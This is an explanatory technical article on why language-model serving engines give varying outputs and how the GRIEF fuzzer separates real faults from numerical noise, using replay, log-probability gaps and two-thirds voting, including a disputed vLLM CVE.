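# Telling reproducible bugs from noise in language model outputs: repeated replay, majority voting and log-probability checks

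## Why the same request can give different outputs

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies and researchers run these models on servers that handle many people's requests at once, and the same request sent twice can return two different answers. Most of this variation is harmless, but some comes from faults, which are defects in the software, hardware or configuration that make the system depart from its specification. To work out whether a strange answer comes from a fault, engineers usually replay the request, count how often the answer returns, and compare the probabilities that the model assigned to each piece of the text.

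### How a model picks the next token

A model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. It produces one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

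*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case in which a customer-support agent built on a language model chooses its next action. The version here is reduced to three candidates, with logits of 2.5 for `lookup_order`, 1.0 for `ask_clarify` and −1.0 for `deny_request`. The toy case treats each name as one token, though in a real vocabulary each would take several. The exponentials of the logits are 12.18, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 15.27. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02.

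| Candidate | Logit | Probability, temperature 1 | Log-probability, temperature 1 | Probability, temperature 0.5 | Probability, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 79.8% | −0.23 | 95.2% | 60.7% |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 17.8% | −1.73 | 4.7% | 28.7% |
| `deny_request` | −1.0 | 2.4% | −3.73 | 0.1% | 10.6% |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token. Engineers prefer it to the plain probability partly because differences are easy to interpret. The gap of 1.5 between the top two candidates equals the gap between their logits and means the first is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely as the second.

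The sampler divides every logit by a setting called the temperature before applying softmax. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the most likely token and high temperatures spread it out, as the last two columns show.

At each step, the model produces these probabilities, and a separate rule, the decoder, picks the token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here `lookup_order`. Services offer it as "temperature zero", which the software has to treat as a special case because dividing by a temperature of zero is undefined. A sampling decoder draws at random instead. If the three probabilities are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, `lookup_order` covers 0 to 0.798, `ask_clarify` covers 0.798 to 0.976, and `deny_request` covers the rest. The decoder generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it, so 0.40 gives `lookup_order`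 and 0.98 gives `deny_request`.

A deterministic algorithm produces these random-looking numbers from a starting value called the random seed, so the same seed with the same probabilities gives the same tokens every time.

The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes the next step from the result, so one changed token changes the input to every later step.

### What a serving engine does

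A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, is software that runs the model for many users together. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of this work. The engine first processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which is called prefill, and then adds one new token per step, which is called decode. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones through an operation called attention, which needs two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The engine stores these vectors in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

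Graphics processors (GPUs) are efficient only when they do a lot of work at once, so the engine gathers requests into a batch and advances each one by one token per step. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, so its size changes constantly. *Vosti* (2026) lists several other shortcuts that engines use. They may split a long prompt into chunks, reuse the cached start of one request for another that begins with the same words (prefix caching), or evict cached text when memory runs short and recompute it later. All of these are supposed to affect speed but not the answers.

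*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the serving engine determines which requests share cached state and which customers' requests are processed in the same batch. A correct engine keeps the content of those requests separate, but they can still affect each other's numerical results because of how computers add numbers.

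### Why the order of addition matters

Harmless variation has two sources. Sampling randomness comes from the decoder choosing tokens at random, and numerical noise comes from rounding in the model's arithmetic. Greedy decoding removes the sampling randomness but not the numerical noise.

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Floating-point addition, unlike exact addition, is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the total.

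In the number formats that language models use, the order of addition can change the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The smallest bfloat16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 0.0027 are added to each other and then to 1, the result rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each rounds away and the result is exactly 1. In the 32-bit format, both orders gave the same sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a program that added eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffling them 10,000 times, and got 102 different totals.

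### From rounding to other people's traffic

This would not matter if a model always added numbers in the same order. Whether it does depends on its kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out single operations such as a matrix multiplication. Most of these operations contain long sums, which the GPU spreads over many cores. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch there are fewer sums than cores, so to keep the cores busy the software splits each sum into pieces and adds up the partial results at the end. This changes how the numbers are grouped, which can change the last digits of the result.

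*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) shows code from an attention kernel in which the batch size directly sets how many pieces each sum is split into. By its formula, the kernel splits the sums for a single long request into 64 pieces, but uses nine pieces when the batch holds eight requests of that length. Bao, Wang and Chen found this code while checking kernels written by AI agents, and 19 of the 83 kernels they could test gave results that depended on the batch. Hand-written kernels behave similarly. *Detent* (2026) reports that FlashAttention-3, an attention kernel, also sets its number of splits based on the batch, and that when several GPUs share one model, the method for combining their partial results changes with the amount of data the batch produces.

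A short program from Thinking Machines Lab isolates the effect. It multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplies 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix, and compares the two results for the shared row. The results are mathematically equal, but on the GPU they differed by as much as 1,669. The inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000 and the sums had 4,096 terms, so that figure is a poor guide to the size of the differences in a real model.

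Batch size on a live server depends on traffic from other users, so it can differ between identical requests. The user cannot see or reproduce that traffic.

To measure the consequences, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 runs can account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have produced at least 72 versions by diverging later. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

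When two runs of the same request diverge, they typically agree for a long stretch first, because a rounding error changes a greedy choice only at a near-tie, where the two leading candidates have almost equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 token positions in a small Qwen model, running each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. The leading token changed at 62 positions, all of them among the 1,405 where the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

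Once two outputs differ by one token, they diverge quickly. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under a load of six requests per second. The two versions of an answer usually shared their first several hundred tokens, but after the first mismatch most had almost no further stretch in common. A single rounding error partway through may therefore be enough to make two answers look like they came from different models.

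### The disputed role of concurrent threads

An older and still common explanation is that outputs vary because the GPU runs thousands of threads at once, the threads finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds their results in that order. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage to dispute it.

The essay's objection begins with an experiment in which a program multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. All the results agree to the last bit, although the GPU runs many threads at once. The order in which threads finish matters only if a kernel uses atomic adds, instructions that let many cores add into one memory cell in whatever order they get there. The essay states that a model's forward pass, the computation that leads from the input text to the logits, typically contains none. With large batches, each core can compute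 complete sums, and where the software does split a sum, it can combine the pieces in a fixed order with little loss of speed. An engine that receives exactly the same set of requests therefore computes the same outputs. The outputs look random to each user because each user controls only one request in the set.

Other engineers mostly agree. Gond and colleagues also find no atomic reductions in the forward pass, and Bao and colleagues call them uncommon there. However, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the classic way of splitting a matrix multiplication merges the pieces with atomic adds, in an order that depends on which piece finishes first, so the older account is right for an engine with such a kernel.

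If thread timing were the cause of the variation, rerunning a request on an idle machine would eventually reveal it. If the batch is the cause, the request can produce the same output a hundred times on the idle machine and still differ from what the busy server produced. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty therefore prefer to describe the variation as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than as noise. In their results, batches of 16, 32 and 64 had exactly the same error statistics, apparently because all three used the same summation rule.

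That result also shows that batch size acts indirectly, by affecting which kernels run. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) found that batch size barely mattered as long as the kernel selection stayed the same. Runs with 8 and with 256 concurrent texts agreed on 99.3% of token log-probabilities. A particular batch size does not reliably cause a fork, either. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt in five batch settings and saw the greedy answer change at token 58 in a batch of eight. When he repeated the whole comparison five times, that model gave the same answer in every run.

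### Variation that does not need a batch

Prefix caching can change an answer even when a request runs alone. If the engine already has the first part of a prompt in its KV cache, it computes only the rest, and this shorter computation can group its additions differently. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang*, a post by SGLang's developers at LMSYS, lists prefix caching and changing batches as reasons why temperature zero does not give repeatable output.

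*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tasks in which a model calls software tools, with requests issued one at a time. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every log-probability in all ten configurations. With caching on, the cached and recomputed versions diverged on both engines tested, including in 37.4% of tasks for one 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision. When the experimenters restored the cache to its earlier state, each version repeated exactly, but the two still differed from each other. The output therefore depended on the cache's contents, which are determined by earlier requests and are not recorded in the request itself. Verma found that turning on prefix caching changed the text for 30 to 52% of prompts across three models.

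Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Some designs cap how many tokens an expert may take, so the other texts in the batch can also affect which experts a token gets, as *DiFR* (2025) notes. The mixture-of-experts models that Verma tested were at least as sensitive to the batch as the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model he compared them with, but the models also differed in size and family, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of routing.

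### Four explanations for one strange output

An anomaly is an unexplained output or server behaviour that looks wrong. It may come from a fault, sampling randomness, numerical noise, or a rare draw that the model's probabilities allow.

Zhao and colleagues found a fault in which one request's entries in the KV cache contaminated another's. The answer to the second request included a value from the first, stated without qualification. Because the server reported no error and the sentence was fluent, a reader who saw only that answer would take it for an ordinary mistake by the model.

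Sampling randomness can make a model respond differently to the same message. At temperature 1, the support agent in the example above sometimes looks up the order and sometimes asks a clarifying question. Given the probabilities in the table, two runs will choose different actions about a third of the time. A customer who learns that a friend got a different response may well report a bug, but neither response shows whether there was one.

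Greedy decoding rules out random sampling as the explanation, which makes numerical noise easy to mistake for a fault. Someone who received one of the eight "New York City" answers and tried again with identical settings would almost certainly get "Queens". The output text doesn't show how close the top two candidate words were in probability. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another.

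A rare draw comes from the same random sampling step as ordinary variation, but here people object to the output itself rather than to its difference from another output. The toy agent denies the request 2.4% of the time, so a service that handles 10,000 such messages will refuse about 240 customers even when every component works to specification. These refusals may be a serious problem, but fixing them means changing the model, the prompt or the temperature, because the engine is not at fault. If a fault in the engine doubled the rate to 4.8%, each refusal would read the same as before, and only a count over many runs could reveal the change.

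Log-probabilities can help rule out causes in some of these cases. If a clean replay, with the request running alone, gives `deny_request` a log-probability of −3.73, the refusal had about a 2.4% chance, so it could plausibly have come from ordinary sampling. A value of −20 would mean a chance of about two in a billion, which would make sampling a poor explanation.

Two requests that look the same can contain different tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the instructions before every prompt, so the tokens changed when test runs continued past midnight. Outputs then differed between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts, in tests that would otherwise have shown no difference. The differences looked just like hardware noise until they held the date constant.

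## A test campaign that confirmed faults by replay, voting and log-probabilities

In May 2026 Zhao and colleagues described GRIEF, a program that searches vLLM and SGLang for faults and then tries to discard the anomalies that noise can explain. To confirm a fault, GRIEF combines replay, repeated runs and log-probabilities. According to Brachfeld's *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (2026), the project grew out of coursework at the University of Maryland.

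GRIEF is a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, each a small variation on an earlier one, and watches for misbehaviour. Most fuzzers vary a file or a string of bytes and look for crashes. As a "greybox" fuzzer, GRIEF also uses some signals from inside the server, such as memory use and KV cache activity, to choose which inputs to vary next.

### Inputs made of overlapping requests

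A serving engine can handle each request correctly when it runs alone and still fail when certain requests overlap. GRIEF therefore takes as input a whole workload, which Zhao and colleagues call a timed request trace. A trace is a list of client actions, each with a time attached. A client may send a request, cancel it, disconnect or wait.

The fuzzer runs a trace on a live server and keeps the trace for further variation if it produced an anomaly or put the server under unusual pressure. It makes new traces by shifting events in time, adding or removing events, or joining pieces of several old traces. It saves the exact sequence and timing of events, so an engineer can rerun the same workload.

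Each request in a trace has two labels. One identifies the request, so that a later "cancel" event can refer to it. The other names a prompt family, and all requests in a family contain exactly the same text, in every run and regardless of what else the server is doing. GRIEF generates these prompts itself. Each has an opening that depends only on the prompt's general shape and an ending specific to the family, so the fuzzer controls which requests share text.

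Prompt families matter for confirmation because comparing two outputs means little if the inputs differed. A family label rules out differences in the text that the fuzzer supplies. It would not have prevented the trouble Cooper and colleagues had with the date in Llama's template, because the template adds the date after the client has sent the prompt.

### From suspicion to confirmation

After every trace, GRIEF runs a set of lightweight behavioural checks. They flag symptoms such as timeouts, long waits for the first token, corrupted output, memory that the server fails to release, and responses that do not fit the order of events. Many of these have causes other than a fault; a request may be slow only because of its place in the queue. GRIEF therefore does not count a flag as a finding, and queues the trace for confirmation.

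To confirm that suspicious text reflects a fault, GRIEF replays the request and compares log-probabilities. It can also examine the engine's records of its KV cache, which is divided into blocks of memory. Zhao and colleagues call this check structural forensics. It can reveal, for example, that a block's recorded identity conflicts with its contents, even before any output has changed. The check works only where the engine publishes such records, and GRIEF needs different rules for different serving modes.

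### The log-probability check, line by line

The check takes five inputs: the original output *y*, the replayed output *y′*, the log-probabilities *L* from the replay, the number of candidates *N*, and a tolerance ε. It returns one of three verdicts.

1. Find *p*, the first position at which *y* and *y′* have different tokens.
2. If there is no such position, return PASS. The replay agrees with the original, and GRIEF drops the anomaly.
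3. Collect the *N* most probable tokens at position *p*, according to the replay.
4. Compute the gap Δ = *L*(replay token) − *L*(original token), using the replay's log-probabilities at position *p* for both.
5. If the original token is among the *N* candidates and Δ is smaller than ε, return FALSEPOSITIVE. The two tokens were nearly tied, so rounding could have swapped them.
6. Otherwise, return TRUEPOSITIVE. Under a clean replay the original token was unlikely, and the difference needs another explanation.

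The algorithm checks only position *p* because that is the last point where the two runs are comparable. Their text is identical up to there, so the next-token probabilities should be the same in both. After *p*, the runs continue different texts.

The replay uses greedy decoding, so its token is the most probable one and Δ cannot be negative. With a tolerance of 0.5, for example, the original token passes if the replay's token is less than e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as likely as the original.

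When the tolerance ε is small, requiring the original token to be among the top *N* rarely makes a difference. For example, with *N* = 5 and ε = 0.5, a token can meet the gap condition and still fall outside the top five only if at least six tokens have similar probabilities. This is possible only when the most likely token has a probability below about 25%.

Other engineers also treat near-ties as harmless. Amazon Web Services tells customers of its AI chips that 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic can produce different leading tokens when the top two logits are very close, even under greedy decoding. It calls this "expected behavior, not a bug". The developers of vLLM use a related rule to test whether a model works correctly in their engine. They compare its output with that of Hugging Face's Transformers library and accept a difference if each program's token is among the other's top candidates.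 The rule doesn't limit the gap in probability, so a token can pass even if it was hundreds of times less likely than the leading one.

### Three worked cases

The examples below are invented, and they use a tolerance of 0.5. In each, the original token is among the top *N*.

| Case | Replay token | Original token | Gap Δ | Verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 45% | 35% | 0.25 | FALSEPOSITIVE | Yes, if rounding swapped them |
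| Large gap | 95% | 0.24% | 5.98 | TRUEPOSITIVE | Yes, if both runs were greedy |
| Original run sampled at temperature 1 | 80% | 20% | 1.39 | TRUEPOSITIVE | No |

The check dismisses the near-tie. With the large gap, the replay's token is about 400 times as likely as the original one. To produce the original token, rounding would have to change the difference between the two log-probabilities by almost 6. Whether 0.5 is the right threshold depends on how large numerical noise is in practice, which engineers have to measure.

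In the last case, the check reports a fault in an engine that worked correctly, because the original run sampled its tokens at random and the replay was greedy. The server gave one token a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The original run drew the less likely token, which should happen one time in five, and the replay picked the more likely one. The log-probability gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which exceeds the tolerance.

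This would happen often, because if an answer contains ten independent choices like this one, sampling departs from the greedy choice at least once in 89% of runs. A larger tolerance is a poor remedy. At ε = 2 the check would clear this sampled token, but it would also clear a real fault that made the engine output a token with 12% probability instead of one with 88%. The original run therefore has to use greedy decoding too.

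Zhao and colleagues report using deterministic decoding for their replays but don't say how they decoded the original runs. They may well have used greedy decoding throughout, since a public report of one of the vLLM flaws, discussed below, concerned output at temperature zero.

### Faults that pass the check

Some corruption does not change any tokens. Suppose damaged data in the KV cache lowers the leading token's probability from 95% to 60%. Greedy decoding still picks that token, so the two outputs match and the verdict is PASS. The same damage might change the answer to another prompt. The algorithm cannot detect the damage here because it receives only the original run's tokens, not their log-probabilities. The cache records may reveal such a fault if the engine publishes them.

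Corruption may also flip a token only where the top candidates are nearly tied. The check then treats the fault as a rounding error, because the two look identical at that position. Zhao and colleagues accept this and call the rule deliberately conservative, since they would rather miss some faults than send developers reports about noise.

They do not discuss a related weakness. The algorithm stops at the first difference, so a harmless one early in the text can hide a serious one later. If rounding swaps two synonyms at token 20 and corrupted memory inserts a wrong number at token 200, the check returns FALSEPOSITIVE and never reaches the number. Long answers are especially vulnerable because rounding has more chances to cause an early difference.

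Finally, the clean replay may contain the same fault as the original run. If an engine loads part of a model incorrectly, every run on that engine is wrong in the same way, so the original and the replay agree and the verdict is PASS. Comparing an engine with itself can only show that its output changes with the conditions of the run. To find an error that is always present, engineers need a reference implementation, which is a trusted version of the same model. This matters less for GRIEF than for a general-purpose test, because GRIEF looks for faults that depend on which requests overlap.

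### The two-thirds vote

When the fuzzer detects an anomaly in the cache records, it reruns the workload *k* times and files a finding only if the anomaly returns in at least ⌈2*k*/3⌉ of those runs (two-thirds, rounded up). The anomaly must therefore return in four of five reruns, or seven of ten. A simple majority would require three and six.

The two-thirds rule is generally stricter than a simple majority, but with three, four or six re-runs, both rules require the same number of recurrences.

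A high threshold filters out accidents, but also real faults that appear only some of the time. A fault that returns in half of all re-runs will usually fail a two-thirds vote. How often it fails depends on *k* and on the reproduction rate, the probability that a single re-run shows the anomaly again.

Zhao and colleagues give the two-thirds threshold only for the structural stage. They mention majority voting in their introduction as part of confirmation in general, but the log-probability algorithm compares the original with a single replay. They do not explain whether or how they combine several of its verdicts.

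### Two opposite uses of replay

The log-probability check and the vote both use replay, but a recurring anomaly means opposite things in each. The log-probability check uses a clean replay, which reruns the suspect request without the suspected cause. If the output stays the same, the cause made no difference and the anomaly is dismissed. The vote uses a recreating replay, which reruns the whole workload, including its timing, so an anomaly that returns is evidence of a fault.

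Suppose a busy server answers 63 to an arithmetic question whose correct answer is 87. If an engineer sends the question again on an idle server and gets 87, something about the busy server probably changed the answer. If the engineer instead reruns the whole workload and gets 87, the wrong answer is hard to reproduce, which makes a one-off accident more likely. A bug report that contains only "It went away when I ran it again" is hard to interpret, because that result is evidence for a fault if the engineer used an idle server and evidence against one if the engineer reran the workload.

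GRIEF resets the server's state between runs because leftover cache contents can change an answer. It also keeps the replay separate from the original execution so that the result does not depend on what the scheduler was doing at the time.

Neither kind of replay is enough on its own. A clean replay can differ from the original because a different batch changed the rounding, and a recreating replay can reproduce the original batch and therefore the same rounding.

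### What the campaigns found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine. They used a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters so that the fuzzer could process many traces. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which the engines' developers confirmed 10. Two had received CVE identifiers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. Their table of results adds up to only 13 vulnerabilities, and they do not explain the difference.

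| Type of failure | Findings | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation between requests | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or loss of service | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 13 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

Brachfeld reported that by July the numbers had changed to 16 vulnerabilities, 10 of them confirmed, and four CVE identifiers. The paper was then under review at a conference.

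Log-probabilities are mostly irrelevant to the slowdowns and crashes. In one test of vLLM, eight clients sent ordinary requests while Zhao and colleagues measured how long each request waited for its first token. The median wait was 12.1 milliseconds over 3,618 requests. Another client then sent valid but disruptive requests, one at a time, for 47 minutes. During that time, only 16 of the ordinary requests received a first token, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. After the disruption stopped, the median returned to 12.2 milliseconds over 3,552 requests. A statistical test is hardly necessary when a change this large appears and disappears with the suspected cause.

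The crash in SGLang was similarly clear. GRIEF found it within about two minutes, and replaying the saved trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds, usually on the first attempt. The trace was essential because the crash came some time after the requests that caused it. The server answered other requests normally in between, so its logs were misleading about the cause.

These results do not show how accurate the confirmation procedure is. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many anomalies the behavioural checks flagged, how many the later stages dismissed, or which stage confirmed each finding. They also do not say whether developers rejected the unconfirmed reports or had not dealt with them yet. The ratio of 10 confirmed findings to 15 is therefore not an error rate, and it does not account for any faults that the procedure dismissed.

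The paper also gives no values for the settings *N*, ε and *k*, and no rate of false alarms or missed faults. Without ε, readers cannot tell which verdict a given gap would have received. The sampled token in the third worked case, for instance, counts as a fault at a tolerance of 1 and as noise at 1.5. Without *k*, they cannot tell whether "two-thirds" meant two runs out of three or 20 out of 30, which are very different amounts of evidence. Another team could copy the design but would have to choose and test the values itself.

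### Three conditions and a wrong answer

To find out whether corrupted state could change what users see, Zhao and colleagues compared three conditions. They used school-level mathematics problems with known answers, from the GSM8K and GSM8K-hard collections, and a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Each problem ran ten times in each condition:

- **Solo:** the problem runs alone on the server.
- **Benign-concurrent:** it runs alongside a normal request.
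- **Trigger-concurrent:** it runs alongside a request meant to set off the suspected fault. Zhao and colleagues call this condition "attack-concurrent".

The solo condition is a clean replay, and the trigger condition is a recreating one. The benign condition helps show why their answers differ. If any second request changes the answer, sharing the server is enough to explain the difference, but if only the trigger request changes it, the cause must be more specific.

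They counted an output as corrupted if its final answer changed from the known correct one, or if it lacked the usual final-answer marker after stable runs in the solo and benign conditions. Differences in wording did not count.

In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 more from her mother. The correct total is 24 + 48 + 15 = 87. The model answered 87 in all ten solo runs and 63 in all ten trigger runs. Its reasoning for the wrong answer was fluent but left out the friend's 24 outfits, adding only 48 and 15.

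Two other published examples show different symptoms. In a question about feeding chickens, the solo answer was 20 and the recorded trigger answer was 40. The model also worked out 20 in the trigger run, but it kept rechecking itself until the output was cut off, and the scoring program recorded the last number in the text. In a question about planting trees, the model first gave the wrong answer, 3,200, and then derived the correct one, 1,240.

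Meanwhile, the answers in the benign condition stayed stable. Zhao and colleagues concluded that neither ordinary decoding variation nor harmless effects of concurrency could explain the changes. They did not report how many problems they tested or what share of the answers went wrong, so the three examples show that the effect can be consistent but not how common it is.

They also tried three unrelated prompts as the trigger request, one of them a long sequence of digits. Each affected answer stayed bit-for-bit identical. They inferred that the wrong answer depends on the affected prompt and its place in the schedule, not on the words of the trigger request.

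### A disputed confirmation

The flaw behind these examples is CVE-2026-7141, whose status has since become doubtful. The user Zyz3366 (2026) reported it to VulDB, a vulnerability database, in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*. According to the report, data left over from one request could influence the answer to another. The evidence was "10/10 run consistency" over several traces, and the report also noted that output varied at temperature zero, where it "should be fully deterministic". VulDB accepted the submission and assigned the identifier. The original entry, published on 27 April 2026 and shown in *CVE-2026-7141 Detail* from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), recommended a patch and mentioned no dispute.

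By 25 August, GCVE's copy of the record (2026) had a "disputed" tag and a note that the proposed patch had not fixed the problem. It quotes an unnamed third party, who argues that vLLM may simply have grouped the requests into batches of different shapes, and so used different kernels and rounded differently. OSV's copy, *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), still had the tag when it was last changed on 28 October.

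The third party's explanation is at least possible, and much of the evidence for a fault also fits it. Ten identical wrong answers rule out random sampling as the cause, but not rounding, because rounding errors repeat exactly when the batches are the same.

The benign condition would be strong evidence against this explanation if the benign request had the same length and timing as the trigger request, but Zhao and colleagues describe it only as a normal request. If its shape was different, the batches were too, and the engine may have used other kernels. The test with three trigger texts does not settle the matter either, because rounding depends mainly on the shape of a batch and much less on the words in it. If anything, that result counts slightly against the theory that the trigger request's own data leaked into the answer, since changing the data should then have changed the answer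 at least some of the time.

The published texts contain another clue. In the problem about baby outfits, the solo and trigger outputs are identical until one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2". In the chicken problem, they first differ where one mentions the three cups and the other the 20 chickens. Both differences are harmless in themselves and look like near-ties, and in both cases the error comes later. In the tree example, the outputs diverge at the second word, where one has "The school" and the other "The total". After "The total number of trees planted is", the model almost has to give a number that it has not yet worked out.

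All three wrong answers could therefore have started with one swapped word, followed by an ordinary mistake by the model. They could also have started with corrupted memory. Zhao and colleagues do not publish the log-probability gaps at these positions, although their algorithm measures them. A gap of 0.1 between "times" and "multiplied" would support the rounding explanation, while a gap of 6 would make it very hard to believe.

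Zhao and colleagues report that maintainers reproduced and acknowledged all seven of their state-corruption findings. An outside programmer, ranjitkumar5-at-acm-dot-org, also replayed traces from the bug report on an unpatched vLLM. In *Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttentionSpec*, a fix proposed in May 2026, the programmer reported that the expected differences returned in three out of three cases for one trace and five out of five for another. For a further trace, 6 of 15 requests gave varying output. These replays make it unlikely that the original observations were accidents of one machine, but, like the ten trials, they show only that the differences recur and do not identify the cause. The programmer had not run the traces on a complete build of the patched engine, which would have been more informative.

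A better test would be to recreate the workload with batch-invariant kernels, which vLLM offers as a setting. If the wrong answers disappear, rounding is the likely cause, although changing the kernels could also suppress a real fault. If they remain, rounding that depends on the batch cannot be the cause. Zhao and colleagues report no such run. According to a summary by the programmer parasol-aser, a user who reported a different vLLM problem did try it, after seeing up to seven versions of an answer in 20 runs at temperature zero. The variation persisted with batch-invariant kernels on and, in separate tests, with prefix caching off.

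## What repeated runs and votes can establish

The evidence for the disputed vLLM flaw included a wrong answer that appeared in all ten runs. Many anomalies recur less reliably, and a count such as three out of ten is harder to interpret. How much such a count can establish depends on the reproduction rate, *p*.

### The chance that a vote confirms a fault

The simplest model treats *k* replays as independent trials, like tosses of a biased coin. Each replay shows the anomaly with the same probability *p*, whatever happened in the others. The chance that it appears in exactly *j* of them is

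C(*k*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*),

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* replays out of *k*. Under the two-thirds rule that Zhao and colleagues use, the chance of confirmation is the sum of this expression over every *j* from ⌈2*k*/3⌉ to *k*.

With three replays, the anomaly must return at least twice to win the majority vote. The probability of this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* is the probability that the anomaly returns in any one replay. For *p* = 0.9, that gives 0.243 + 0.729, or 97.2%. For *p* = 0.3, it gives 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%.

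| Reproduction rate | 3 replays (2 needed) | 10 replays (7 needed) | 30 replays (20 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 98.7% | 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 65.0% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 17.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 1.1% | 0.004% |

More replays make a two-thirds vote better at confirming a fault that almost always returns, but worse at confirming an intermittent one. As the number of replays, *k*, grows, the share that show the anomaly settles near *p*, the chance that any one replay shows it. If *p* is 0.3, three replays reach the two-thirds threshold by luck about one time in five, but thirty replays almost never do. Extra replays make the vote a more accurate test of whether the anomaly returns at least two-thirds of the time. An intermittent fault returns less often than that, so the vote becomes more likely to dismiss it.

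Because the required number of recurrences is rounded up, five replays need four, which is 80%. At *p* = 0.9, five replays confirm the fault 91.9% of the time, less often than three replays do. Running a multiple of three replays avoids the rounding.

A harmless variation that recurs in 20% of replays passes a vote as often as a real fault with the same reproduction rate, about 10% of the time for a vote of three and about 0.09% of the time for a vote of ten.

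### Comparing rates instead of counting to a threshold

It is usually more informative to ask whether the anomaly returns more often with the suspected cause than without it. An engineer can run the workload the same number of times with and without the suspected cause, keeping everything else the same, and compare how many runs show the anomaly.

Suppose the anomaly appears in 9 of 30 suspect runs and in none of 30 control runs. A two-thirds vote needs 20 recurrences and dismisses it. Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that the condition makes no difference, in which case the nine anomalies could equally well have fallen on any nine of the 60 runs. The chance that all nine land among the 30 suspect runs is 30/60 × 29/59 × … × 22/52, which is about 0.001. That is the one-sided p-value. (The p-value has nothing to do with the reproduction rate *p*, despite the letter.)

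Extra replays strengthen a comparison between suspect and control runs. If the anomaly appears in 30% of suspect runs and no control runs, the p-value falls from about 0.11 with 10 runs per condition to 0.010 with 20 and 0.001 with 30. If the true reproduction rate is 0.3 and the control never shows the anomaly, 30 runs per condition will give a p-value below 0.05 about 97% of the time. A two-thirds vote on the same 30 suspect runs would confirm the fault about once in 27,000 attempts.

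The result depends on the control runs. If the anomaly had also appeared in three of the 30 control runs, the p-value would rise to about 0.05. If the control request is shorter than the suspect one, or arrives at a different time, it is batched differently, which changes the rounding. A small p-value then shows that the condition affects the output, but not that there is a bug. The argument over CVE-2026-7141 more or less stalled on this point.

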